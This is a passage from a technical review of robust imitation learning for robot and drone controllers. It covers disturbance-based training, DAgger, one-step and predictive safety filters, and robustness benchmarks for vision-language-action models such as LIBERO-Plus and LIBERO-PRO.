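Stronger pushes gave safer controllers in all three tasks. Both groups warn that if the pushes are too strong, the expert can no longer recover and the demonstrations become useless, but none of the tabulated bounds is high enough to show this. Ciftci and colleagues recommend bounds of 20% to 30% as the best compromise between safety and performance. But in their taxiing test, a controller trained with a 30% bound still left the runway in 63% of rollouts, so the right bound seems to depend heavily on the task.

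### Aimed pushes and random noise

Ciftci and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise, uniform noise or DART, which matches the noise to the learner's own errors, made the wheeled robot no safer than plain cloning did. Results for the aircraft were similar. Qiu and colleagues found that random noise improved neither safety nor success on the four-legged robot, while DART helped somewhat and aimed pushes helped most.

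A likely reason is that random pushes largely cancel out. Twenty one-unit pushes, each to the left or right at random, typically add up to four or five units, whereas twenty one-unit pushes towards the obstacle add up to twenty.

Qiu and colleagues also tried generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains the controller by trial and error until a second network can't distinguish its behavior from the expert's. With fewer than 60 demonstrations, GAIL's collision rate was about as low as with aimed pushes, but it reached the goal much less often. Its robots circled the obstacles or missed a nearby goal.

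Random noise helped on a simulated race car, where a small push at high speed puts the car in an unfamiliar state. Qiu and colleagues tested the best network from each method on a track it had not trained on. The network trained by plain imitation averaged 26 metres before it crashed or finished the lap, compared with 43 metres with uniform noise in training, 49 with Gaussian noise and 68 with aimed pushes.

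Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Support2Sim* that noise made an even larger difference for a robot arm. For each of four simulated tasks, they trained two networks on 3,000 successful demonstrations by a scripted expert. For one network, they added random noise to the arm's commands in every second demonstration.

| Task | Plain cloning | Cloning with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Place a banana on a box | 0 of 128 | 108 of 128 |
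| Stack two boxes | 0 of 64 | 122 of 128 |
| Move a marker | 0 of 128 | 110 of 128 |
| Move a box off a bowl | 4 of 128 | 126 of 128 |

The test made only small changes to the starting positions of the arm and the object, with no wind, sensor error or wrong parameters. The network trained by plain imitation failed because its own errors accumulated over 1,200 to 1,900 control steps. Both networks had the same number of demonstrations, so the gain came from what the demonstrations contained. The noise level was fixed, consistent with the proof by Zhang and colleagues that a single level can be enough.

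These results are consistent if noise helps when it produces the kind of recovery the task needs. To pick up a banana, the arm has to correct small deviations in every direction, and random noise produces many of these. Avoiding an obstacle requires recovering from a few particular states that random noise rarely reaches.

Making the noise more realistic may add little. Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, trained hovering quadrotors in several kinds of simulated wind, from simple to very detailed, and tested them across the different kinds. The results barely depended on the training wind, and random gusts, the structured model that needed the least computation, ranked first in every test. The force the rotors could produce limited the drones' performance. Huang used reinforcement learning and compared kinds of wind,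 so the study doesn't show that an imitation-learned controller can do without wind in training.

### Experts that give poor advice

On the race car, DAgger did worse than plain cloning. The expert was a simple program that steered towards the nearest point on a stored racing line. This works well close to the line, but in the states the learner reached, the program's commands were aggressive and inconsistent, and the learner copied them. In Tagliabue and How's study, the expert was an MPC, which replans from whatever state it is given, and DAgger raised success in wind from 0% to 97.6%.

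DAgger's benefit therefore depends on how well the expert performs away from its usual path. A developer can check this before training by starting the expert from a sample of the states that a half-trained network reaches. With a suitable expert, DAgger and aimed pushes work well together. On the wheeled robot, Ciftci and colleagues found that combining them was safer than using DAgger alone and gave better task performance than using aimed pushes alone.

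Human experts find it hard to steer against constant pushes. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) leaves the expert's demonstrations undisturbed and calculates offline how much noise to add to the data. The expert takes over from the learner only when they judge it necessary. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) describes a method that needs no extra demonstrations. A model learns the joint distribution of observations and actions in the existing data and generates new observation-action pairs from it.

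### Real flights after aimed training

Qiu and colleagues tested their method on a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor that sensed obstacles with eight distance sensors. In simulation, they started each controller from 100 evenly spaced positions along a line. The copy trained without aimed pushes was safe in 41% of runs, and the copy trained with them was safe in 73%. They then rebuilt the obstacle course and flew the quadrotor with each controller from 12 evenly spaced positions. The copy trained without pushes completed 3 flights, and the copy trained with them completed 9.

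If the two controllers had the same underlying rate, a split at least as uneven as 9 of 12 against 3 of 12 would have a probability of about 0.04 by Fisher's exact test, so the flights favour the aimed training, but not strongly. Both controllers flew from the same 12 positions, which calls for a paired test, but Qiu and colleagues do not give the paired results. Depending on how the failures overlapped, McNemar's test would give a p-value between 0.03 and 0.15.

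Qiu and colleagues also report that the plain copy's safety rate fell from 41% in simulation to 25% in reality, while the other copy's held steady. Twelve flights are too few to establish a drop this small. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.36, and at a 41% rate about five of the 12 flights would have been safe instead of three. A replay gives better evidence of a sim-to-real gap. When they put the simulated drone in the state just before a real collision, the plain copy avoided the obstacle.

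All these probabilities are calculated as if the starts were random, but the starts were evenly spaced. One network got through one arrangement of obstacles from 41% of one starting line. Evenly spaced starts measure that share more precisely than 100 random starts would, but they don't measure how well the network does in other arrangements.

In an earlier test on a similar drone, Ciftci and colleagues varied the obstacle layout and used a human pilot as the expert. They flew each controller five times through each of four obstacle courses, two of which were new to it. The controller trained by imitation alone collided in 11 of its 20 flights, while the one trained with targeted disturbances had no collisions.

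### The price in nominal performance

In the table of disturbance bounds, the cost of safe rollouts rises as the failure rate falls. From the weakest pushes to the strongest, it rises by 6% for the wheeled robot and 48% for the aircraft. The aircraft's cost is its squared distance from the centreline, so the typical distance grew by a smaller percentage, from about 3.1 to 3.8 metres on a runway 20 metres wide. That seems a small increase given that the aircraft left the runway in 11% of rollouts instead of 66%.

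Part of the rise in cost may come from how Ciftci and colleagues average it. A safer controller also survives the difficult starts, which probably need longer detours, and those rollouts then enter its average. Comparing costs only on starts that both controllers survive would remove this effect.

The flip gives a cleaner example because Tagliabue and How tried both narrow and wide sampling, with one demonstration and 100 extra states per step. With cloning, the narrow version's cost in still air was within 9% of the expert's on average, while the wide version's differed by 291%. In wind, the gap was 562% for the narrow version and 89% for the wide one. The narrow version also broke a limit in 10% of flights in wind, while the wide one never did. Nine further demonstrations without extra states cut the wide version's gap in still air to 33%, so a developer can reduce that gap by training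 on ordinary flights at the end.

### Robust training against a filter

On the race car, Qiu and colleagues tested all four combinations of robustness training and a safety filter. The filter simulated the next 50 steps and handed control to an MPC program if it predicted a collision. It lowered the collision rate of both copies, but the copy trained with aimed pushes collided less without the filter than the plain copy did with it. The plain copy sometimes drove straight at the kerb at high speed, and the filter intervened too late for it to recover.

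In the aircraft test, Ciftci and colleagues gave a filter the aircraft's true position. It kept the plain copy on the runway, but the copy did not return to the centreline. A filter that estimated the position from camera images was little better than no filter, even with 10,000 extra training images. Adding a filter to the robust copy reduced its failures further, with little loss of performance.

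Ciftci and colleagues also added a filter to the plain copy in the real drone tests. With the filter, the drone collided in none of five flights through the simplest course and in two of five through a harder one, where it had collided in three without the filter. The filter's model assumed that the drone tilts as soon as it receives a command, but the real drone responds after a delay. When they simulated the filter's intervention without that delay, the drone avoided the obstacles.

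## Simulation experiments with and without a safety filter

On the race car, the safety filter sometimes intervened too late, and on the small drone, its model left out the response delay. How often such failures occur depends on how far ahead a filter predicts, how accurate its model is and which action it substitutes. Most published experiments use either a one-step filter built on a barrier function or a predictive filter that plans several steps ahead.

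### The one-step filter

At every control step, a one-step filter solves a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program:

minimise |u − u_c|², subject to a·u ≥ b.

Here u_c is the action that the learned controller proposes and u is the action that the machine carries out. The inequality is the barrier condition, written out for the current state. The filter computes the vector a and the number b from the barrier function h and a model of the machine. If u_c already satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it on unchanged. If not, the filter adds the smallest correction that satisfies it. For a single condition, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, write the answer as a formula, so the computer doesn't have to search for it:

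u = u_c + (b − a·u_c) a/|a|².

Suppose a robot that takes velocity commands is half a metre from a wall. Its controller commands 1 metre per second towards the wall and 0.4 metres per second along it. If the barrier condition limits the approach speed, in metres per second, to the remaining distance in metres, the filter cuts the approach speed to 0.5 metres per second and leaves the speed along the wall unchanged. At 10 centimetres from the wall, the limit is 0.1 metres per second.

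Many machines are controlled through thrust or acceleration and can't change speed instantly, so distance to the limit alone makes a poor barrier function. The braking distance is usually subtracted from it. A spacecraft that can decelerate by at most 0.082 m/s² needs 1.5 metres to stop from 0.5 m/s, so its filter has to act at least that far from the limit.

### The predictive filter

A predictive filter does not need a formula for the safe states. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, require only a small set of states in which a simple controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely, such as hovering or standing still. At each control step, their filter works as follows:

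1. It searches for a plan of N actions that respects every limit and ends in the safe set. Among all such plans, it picks the one whose first action is closest to the proposed action.
2. If it finds a plan, the machine carries out the first action. A proposed action that leaves a way to safety therefore goes through unchanged.
3. If it finds no plan, the machine follows the rest of the last plan that worked.
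4. Once that plan has run out, the machine is in the safe set and the simple controller takes over.

For example, a drone might be flying at 3 metres per second towards a net 2.4 metres away, and be able to brake at up to 2 metres per second squared. Its controller outputs a command to hold speed for the next tenth of a second. The drone would then be 2.1 metres from the net but need 2.25 metres to stop, so no safe plan starts with that action. The filter instead commands braking at about 1 metre per second squared, which is just enough to keep a full stop possible.

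This basic version assumes that the model is exact. In the full version, the limits become tighter at later steps of the plan, because the real state may lie anywhere in a tube that widens with time. Wabersich and Zeilinger choose the tube so that it contains the real state with a specified probability.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a comparison of related methods, identifies a weakness in backup-based filters, which test whether the backup manoeuvre is feasible rather than whether the controller itself would have stayed safe. If the backup is an emergency stop, the filter can override a drone that was about to turn away from the net. An intervention therefore does not prove that the controller would have crashed.

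### A spacecraft near its target

*Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Meinert, Baldauf and colleagues, 2026) applied a one-step filter to a spacecraft that services a satellite. The spacecraft first flies around the satellite to a waiting point 15 metres away, without entering a keep-out sphere with a 10-metre radius. It then approaches to 2.3 metres, staying inside a cone whose sides are 3 degrees from the centre line.

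The expert is an MPC controller that includes the barrier condition in its planning. Meinert and colleagues started with about 81,000 training pairs, then ran five rounds of a method like DAgger, in which they also penalised the network whenever its action violated the barrier condition. Their filter also includes a requirement that steers the spacecraft towards its destination. The filter can relax this requirement with a penalty, but not the safety condition.

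The experiments tested five controllers in a detailed orbital simulator. Each controller has to deliver a new action every 100 milliseconds, and all times are given in milliseconds.

| Controller | Average time | Peak time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC with a plain distance limit | 10.3 | 39.9 | Could not meet the distance and thrust limits together |
| Simple linear controller with filter | 4.2 | 16.9 | Safe, but ran along the edge of the safe region with rapidly switching thrust |
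| Expert MPC | 14.3 | 125.4 | Safe |
| Plain cloned copy | 1.3 | 2.9 | Left the approach cone and did not settle at the waiting points |
| Safety-aware copy with filter | 5.8 | 17.8 | Safe, on a slightly longer path |

Peak times matter more than averages here. The expert averages well under the 100-millisecond limit, but its slowest step exceeds that limit, while the filtered copy's slowest step takes less than a fifth of it. On a cheap microcontroller, the filtered copy took 28.1 milliseconds on average and 32.8 at most.

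The safety results are much weaker evidence, because all five controllers flew from the same starting state, about 30 metres from the satellite. Even if that start had been drawn at random, one safe run would only rule out failure rates above 95%. Comparing the two copies can't isolate the filter's effect either, because the filtered copy was also trained with extra data and a safety penalty. The run with the simple linear controller does show that the filter can keep a spacecraft safe without help from training, at least from this start.

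Meinert and colleagues measured the effect of the safety penalty separately, over 50 simulated runs. The filter made smaller corrections after training with the penalty than after the same training without it. They add that ordinary DAgger might match this result after more rounds, so the penalty may mainly reduce the amount of data needed.

### A flexible arm with the wrong stiffness

An earlier study, *Safe Imitation Learning of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Flexible Robots* (Mamedov, Reiter and colleagues, 2022), came closer to the two-by-two comparison. It simulated an arm with two flexible links that had to reach targets near a wall and the ground. The expert was again an MPC controller, and DAgger trained a policy to imitate it from 100 demonstrations plus 500 more collected during training.

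A predictive safety filter was placed after the imitation-learned controller. Because the filter only has to find a safe plan, not an optimal one, it used a cruder model of the flexible links and a shorter planning horizon than the expert controller. The learned controller and filter together were still more than eight times faster than the expert.

Over 100 test tasks, the safety filter greatly reduced the imitation-learned controller's limit violations but left the arm further from its targets. Mamedov and colleagues then made the simulated links 10% less stiff without adjusting any controller for the change. The unfiltered learned controller violated the limits more often, while the filtered one's results barely changed. The safety margins, set by rule of thumb, were evidently wide enough for this error, but a single test at 10% does not show how large an error they can handle.

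The filter also worked better with the imitation-learned controller than with one trained by reinforcement learning, which still broke limits occasionally. The imitation-learned controller had copied an expert that kept clear of the obstacles, and it broke the limits less often even without a filter.

### Filters that cause covariate shift

A filter can itself cause covariate shift. When it changes an action to prevent a collision, the machine may end up in a state that the expert never visited.

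In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) measured how safety filters affect task completion. They trained a robot arm on 200 human demonstrations for each of three simulated tasks, then added a ball that moved around the table. One filter used a barrier function to push the arm away from the ball. Their own filter, PACS, keeps the arm on its planned path and only slows it down. It checks many times a second whether the arm could still stop before the ball could reach it, and brakes if not. The results table gives the share of 100 rollouts that completed the task.

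| Filter | Lift a block | Move a can | Fit a square nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| Barrier function | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Braking along the path | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |

Braking works only if the network's inputs during slower motion still resemble its training data. On their real robot, Römer and colleagues therefore gave the network camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so a paused arm produces much the same input as a moving one.

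On that robot, which sorted blocks while a person reached for others, 80% of 30 rollouts succeeded with braking and 43% with the barrier filter. Recorded paths showed that the barrier filter pushed the arm outside the region covered by the demonstrations. Across all the real tasks, the unfiltered controllers completed 79% of rollouts, all with at least one violation. A violation here means that the arm was moving too fast when a collision was possible, even if it touched no one.

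*PC-Diffuser* (2026) applies the same idea to driving, with a filter that can change the car's acceleration but not its steering.

Braking along the path works when the hazard moves away, as a person's hand does after a few seconds, but a wall stays in place. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, simulated a car with a choice of four parking spaces. The car's controller, trained by reinforcement learning, rated four possible routes at each step. With a filter that tracked only the top-rated route, the car never hit anything, but when a wall blocked that route, it stopped in front of the wall and failed in all 50 scenarios.

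In 50 matching scenarios without the wall, the same filter succeeded every time when planning 2 seconds ahead, but the car stalled when the filter planned only 1 second ahead. Jun and Joa's own filter evaluates all four routes in a single optimisation. With it, the car reached a parking space in 98 of the 100 scenarios when planning 1 second ahead and in 99 when planning 2 seconds ahead. There were again no collisions, so the safety rate would not distinguish these filters.

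### A filter with a perfect model

All these filters rely on models that are at least slightly wrong, which makes it hard to tell whether a failure comes from the model or from the rest of the filter. In simulation, the filter can avoid this problem by using an exact copy of the simulator as its model. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) takes this approach for robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

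Most of the experiments used a model called π0.5 on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. The model outputs ten actions at a time, and the robot carries out five before the next decision. Its output is partly random, so the same images can lead to different actions. At each decision, Bolla's filter

1. saves the simulator's state, tries out the proposed ten actions and restores the state;
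2. lets the robot go ahead if the trial run broke no safety limit;
3. otherwise tries 15 other action sequences sampled from the same network and picks the one with the fewest violations;
4. if all 16 are unsafe, also tries two fallback movements, which lift the gripper straight up or up and away from the nearest object that is not part of the task.

An episode counted as unsafe if the arm moved such an object by more than 5 millimetres, pressed on anything with more than 200 newtons, hit itself, or tilted a carried object too far.

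Bolla ran each episode with and without the filter, using the same task, layout and random noise in the network. The 95% intervals for the differences come from resampling whole groups of episodes that shared a layout. In 200 pairs of episodes from the LIBERO-10 task set, the safety rate rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, a gain of 23.5 percentage points (interval 17.5 to 29.5). The filter made 50 unsafe episodes safe and three safe ones unsafe. The success rate fell from 88.0% to 83.0%, a loss of 5 points (interval 2 to 8).

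On another set, LIBERO-Spatial, the safety rate rose by 11.5 points across 400 pairs, with an interval of 7.8 to 15.8. Safety improved in all eight combinations of model and benchmark that Bolla tried.

A perfect model gives an upper limit for a filter with the same options and the same rule for choosing among them, because no learned model can predict the simulator better than the simulator itself. If the filter with the perfect model had raised safety by only 2 points, improving a learned model would have been pointless, and the developer would have needed better options instead.

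The limit applies only to this filter, and a different rule or a better fallback might be safer. The limit is also not a strict upper bound on the safety rate of whole episodes. The rule covers only the next half second, so a worse model could occasionally lead to an action that happens to turn out better later.

The episodes that stayed unsafe suggest that the filter was limited by its available options and short horizon. On LIBERO-10, Bolla found no safe sequence among 64 samples from the network at 44% of the decisions where the proposed actions were unsafe. The filter therefore relied heavily on the fallbacks. A version that tried only the fallbacks came within 3.5 points of the full filter's safety rate on LIBERO-10 and within 0.8 points on LIBERO-Spatial. It lowered the success rate on LIBERO-10 slightly more, by 7 points instead of 5.

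### How accurate the model has to be

Bolla then gave the filter slightly wrong positions for the objects that the robot was not touching. With a median error of 3.18 millimetres, the filter lost 70% of its safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial. It lost 34% on LIBERO-10, but the interval there overlapped with that of the filter with exact positions.

Part of the loss comes from the 5-millimetre limit. If the error alone puts an object more than 5 millimetres from its starting point, the filter treats the limit as already broken and can't warn of a new violation. When Bolla removed this effect by letting the error enter only through the predicted motion, the losses fell to 39% and 21%.

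Small errors impaired the filter's ability to choose safe actions far more than its ability to detect unsafe ones. In a test on saved decisions from LIBERO-Spatial, the filter still recognised unsafe proposals very well with a median error of 2.35 millimetres. But when the proposal was unsafe and some of the 16 options were safe, the filter chose a safe option 61% of the time, down from 100%, compared with 28% for random choice.

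Learned models had the same weakness. Bolla trained several networks to predict whether an action would cause a violation. They separated dangerous from harmless situations fairly well, but a network that received only the state did just as well. When the other networks compared a safe and an unsafe action in the same state, they ranked them correctly about 55% of the time. Good overall accuracy at predicting violations is therefore weak evidence that a model can run a filter.

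A low median error can also be misleading. A network that estimated object positions from images had a median error of 0.56 millimetres on the objects outside the task, but one estimate in ten was off by 3.4 millimetres or more. Its estimates preserved 6.5 points less of the safety gain than estimates with artificial errors of nearly the same median.

Bolla's exact filter is a research tool that a robot could not use in practice. It needed 5 to 8 seconds to choose an alternative when the proposed actions were unsafe, but the robot carries out its five actions in a quarter of a second. A real robot also has no exact model of the world, and its masses and friction coefficients are uncertain.

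*Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* deals with both problems by simulating less. Its filter simulates the whole plan once, with the most likely mass and friction, and finds the moments when the grip is closest to slipping or a motor is closest to its limit. It then repeats only those moments, one simulation step each, for 2,304 combinations of mass and friction. If the risk is too high, the robot can first make a careful test movement to narrow down the unknown values. Because every repeated step starts from the state that the most likely values produced, the filter can miss an error that builds up gradually before the critical moment.

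### Correcting the observations instead of the actions

When sensors are inaccurate, a filter can correct the controller's input instead of its output. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares the two approaches in simulated drone traffic. In each episode, about 65 delivery drones followed fixed routes that crossed and merged, and each avoided the others by slowing down, holding its speed or speeding up. The drones' controller was trained by reinforcement learning with accurate satellite navigation.

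In the tests, an adversary shifted the reported positions by up to 60 metres and the speeds by up to 2 metres per second, so that dangerous encounters looked harmless. Both filters first computed the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the faulty data. The action filter then checked the controller's action against a barrier condition for that situation and replaced it if necessary. The observation filter passed the worst-case situation to the controller as if it were real and did not change the resulting action.

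Filtering the actions made almost no difference, but filtering the observations reduced near collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode, averaged across the levels of degradation. In a near collision, two drones came within 100 metres of each other. The average closest approach grew from 250 to 375 metres.

With accurate navigation, near collisions rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode when the observation filter was added, or from about two to about eight over 100 episodes. If the events were independent, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 11% of the time, so harm from the filter is plausible but not established.

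Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the methods' time horizons. Their barrier condition covers one step of 1 second, while the controller had learned to resolve encounters over many steps, and overriding one action can disrupt the whole sequence. At the most cautious setting, the action filter replaced up to 100% of the controller's choices without making the traffic safer. It also did worse when the barrier function gave more weight to closing speed, because it then intervened in encounters that the controller would have resolved anyway. The same change hardly affected the observation filter.

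This explanation fits the results, but Zongo and Wei did not test it directly, for instance with an action filter that plans several steps ahead. They designed the barrier function by hand and added it after training. With only three possible actions, the filter could make only coarse corrections. They also assumed that each drone's heading was correct and that the operator knew roughly how bad the navigation errors could be. When the filter was set for errors much smaller than the real ones, near collisions stayed frequent. The observation filter does not guarantee safety by itself, because safety depends entirely on how the controller responds.

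That dependence matters for imitation learning because a worst-case observation could lie outside the learned controller's training data if the expert seldom had close encounters.

### Can a controller trained with a filter do without it?

If training with a filter taught a network to act safely, the developer could remove the filter before deployment and save computing time. Yang and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning in a simple simulation where a robot crosses a square area with randomly placed obstacles. In some versions, a filter corrected the robot's actions during training. Some versions lowered the reward whenever the proposed action broke the barrier condition or differed from the filter's correction. The table gives the share of 1,000 random test layouts in which the robot reached its goal without a collision.

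| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The network trained with the filter but not the penalty depended completely on the filter. Without it, the network did worse than the one trained without a filter, probably because the filter had made every dangerous command harmless during training, so without the penalty nothing discouraged the network from giving such commands.

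Even when the controller was trained with both the filter and the penalty, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. Training with the filter also added little to training with the penalty alone in these conditions, with success rates of 92.7% and 91.9%, a difference within sampling error. The gap was larger when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion, with success rates of 91.7% for the filter and penalty and 87.6% for the penalty alone. They do not report repeated training runs, so part of this gap could be due to chance variation in training.

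Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot with both and then removed the filter. The real robot walked around obstacles and climbed stairs, but they give no failure rate for these trials.

The same risk exists in imitation learning. If a developer runs DAgger with the filter on, the filter keeps the learner out of states it would otherwise reach, so the expert never labels them. Meinert and colleagues' penalty for unsafe actions corresponds to Yang and colleagues' penalty, but Meinert's group kept the filter in place after training.

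### Do filters only hide poor controllers?

A good filter can give a bad controller a perfect safety rate, as with the hovering drone and the car parked in front of a wall. Results obtained with a filter may therefore be evidence about the filter alone. Measuring how much the filter intervenes and how many rollouts are both safe and successful helps to assess the controller itself.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the objection is right. An imitation-learned robot arm, deliberately trained on some unsafe demonstrations, had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. One filter switched to a separate safety controller whenever it predicted a spill. Another used a learned barrier function to look for a safe action close to the one the arm's controller proposed. Each version had 60 trials on the real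 robot, 20 from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Safe, but did not lift the bag | Lifted the bag safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 0 | 23 |
| Switching | 0 | 37 | 23 |
| Barrier function | 0 | 12 | 48 |

The switching filter raised the safety rate from 38% to 100% but did not increase the number of successful lifts, because every run that would have ended in a spill stalled instead. The barrier filter was just as safe and more than doubled the number of successful lifts, because it guided the arm to a better grip on the bag instead of stopping it.

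In a simulated driving task, the unfiltered controller was safe in 41% of runs, and both kinds of filter raised this to 100%. When the filters intervened, the switching filter changed the steering command by an average of 2.0 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.1 for the barrier filter.

The barrier filter of Nakamura and colleagues succeeded, whereas that of Römer and colleagues ruined nearly every rollout. This may be because Nakamura and colleagues trained their filter on the kinds of action that the task requires, while the other filter pushed the arm away from a moving object without regard to the task. Even so, Nakamura and colleagues' filter sometimes pushed the arm into states that its demonstrations did not cover, which contributed to 12 stalls in 20 trials from one of the three starting positions.

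Bolla's results on LIBERO-10 show a filter improving a controller that was already competent. The published rates determine how the 200 episodes divide:

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Successful and safe | 124 | 163 |
| Successful but unsafe | 52 | 3 |
| Safe but unsuccessful | 17 | 25 |
| Neither | 7 | 9 |

The safety filter raised the number of episodes that were both safe and successful by 39, although the overall success rate fell from 88% to 83%. Without the filter, 52 of the 176 successful episodes had broken a safety limit. The filter changed the robot's actions at only 4.9% of decisions, so π0.5 still chose most of them.

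The controller needed the safety filter even though the filter rarely intervened, since nearly 30% of the episodes were unsafe without it.

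## Perturbation benchmarks for camera-based robot controllers

Bolla ran π0.5 in LIBERO's standard scenes, where it already completed most of its tasks. Other researchers change those scenes, for instance by moving the camera or the objects, and measure how often such controllers still succeed. Many controllers that complete about 95% of standard rollouts fail most rollouts after some of these changes.

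### Vision-language-action models and LIBERO

Vision-language-action models such as π0.5 are large imitation-learned controllers that act on camera images and a written instruction. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it to copy recorded robot demonstrations. OpenVLA, an early open model with about 7 billion parameters, learned from more than 970,000 robot recordings. It divides the range of each action component into 256 intervals and predicts which one to use, much as a language model predicts the next word.

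LIBERO contains 130 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, with 50 human demonstrations of each. The usual test covers 40 of them, with 50 rollouts per task, in four sets of ten called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long (also called LIBERO-10). The best scores are close to the maximum, and *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 99.0%.

These scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The test repeats the training tasks with the same instructions, objects and goals. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that only the objects' starting positions change, by amounts too small to see. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a network with only 90 million parameters that receives a code for each task instead of the written instruction. It averaged about 97.5%, although they tuned it separately for each set and kept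 the best of several saved versions. A controller can therefore score highly on LIBERO without understanding language.

### LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered the 40 tasks in seven ways. It moved or turned the main camera, changed the arm's starting pose, reworded the instruction, changed the lighting, replaced the background textures, degraded the images with blur or fog, and rearranged the objects or added new ones. The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the ten controllers it tested.

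| Controller | Standard | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| The same, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

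Camera and starting-pose changes lowered success rates the most, with several controllers falling from about 95% to below 30%. A wrist-mounted camera helped OpenVLA-OFT a great deal when the main camera moved, probably because the close-up view of the gripper stayed the same.

A controller that ignores its instructions would also lose little when they are reworded, so the modest losses from rewording are weak evidence that the controllers understand language well. Fei and colleagues tested this by giving OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success on the Object tasks barely changed, so the images alone must have been enough to identify the task. When they kept the scene the same but asked for a different object, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually fetched the original object.

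Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 variants for the published benchmark and removed those that all or most of their models solved, which left 10,030. The benchmark is therefore harder than a random sample from the same ranges.

### Moved objects and memorised motions

Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, changes the appearance of objects, their positions, the wording of instructions, the task or the surroundings. When objects swapped positions in its main position test, OpenVLA and π0 failed in every set of tasks, and π0.5 succeeded in 8% to 38% of rollouts, depending on the set. OpenVLA still succeeded in at least 81% of rollouts with altered objects and 96% with reworded instructions.

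Memorised motions would explain this pattern. Each object is in nearly the same place in all 50 demonstrations, so a network that repeats a stored movement towards that place fits the training data about as well as one that finds the object. The two differ only when the object moves. Zhou and colleagues describe cases in which the arm closed its gripper on empty air after they removed the target, picked up an unrelated item they had put in its place, and made almost the same movement when the instruction was "xxx". These individual examples do not show how common the behaviour is.

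Singh and Kanjilal (2026) measured the effect more finely in *RageVLA* by moving the target object in 7-centimetre steps along each of two directions. π0.5 succeeded in all 200 rollouts without a shift, in about 91% of rollouts at 7 centimetres, in 60% at 14, and in none at 35. A controller that only replayed a stored motion would miss an object shifted by 14 centimetres, so π0.5 must partly correct for the object's position. OpenVLA and π0 come closer to pure replay, since Zhou and colleagues found that both failed completely at shifts beyond 14 centimetres.

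Singh and Kanjilal also trained a controller, RageVLA, on about 133,000 simulated demonstrations with the objects and furniture rearranged. A separate network gives RageVLA a list of the objects and their positions. When they shuffled the positions in that list but left the camera images unchanged, success in the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. Shuffling would not have affected a controller that replayed stored motions. With correct positions, RageVLA succeeded in 86.5% of rollouts after a 28-centimetre shift in one direction, but only 49.5% in the other. Singh and Kanjilal changed the training data and the inputs together, so their experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

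When Jiang and colleagues redrew LIBERO's starting positions from the same narrow distribution, the success rates of three controllers changed by less than one point. The controllers had therefore not memorised the particular test scenes. LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO test controllers outside the training distribution, where a drop in success may reflect weak generalisation rather than memorisation.

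Faults in LIBERO-PRO also exaggerate some of the failures. Its task test changes the goal, but Singh and Kanjilal found that the usual software still passes the old instruction to the controller. π0.5 scores 1% on this test on the public leaderboard, compared with 26% in a separate run with the correct instruction. At the largest position shifts, some files put the object out of the arm's reach or the basket off the table. For 35-centimetre shifts in one direction, half of the rollouts were impossible, and excluding them raises RageVLA's success rate from 44.5% to 83%. This does not raise π0.5's rate, because it also failed the possible rollouts.

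### Scores in late 2026

Newer controllers do much better on LIBERO-Plus, even without training on altered scenes. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported in October that the ABot-M0 model scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus. The model in *MachEmbodied-U0* scored 82.5% on LIBERO-Plus, and *ZimaBlue* (2026) reported 86.7%. In November, *Beyond Which* (2026) reported a model that scored 98.9% on LIBERO, 88.2% on LIBERO-Plus and 62.2% on LIBERO-PRO. The larger version of RageVLA scored 73% on LIBERO-PRO.

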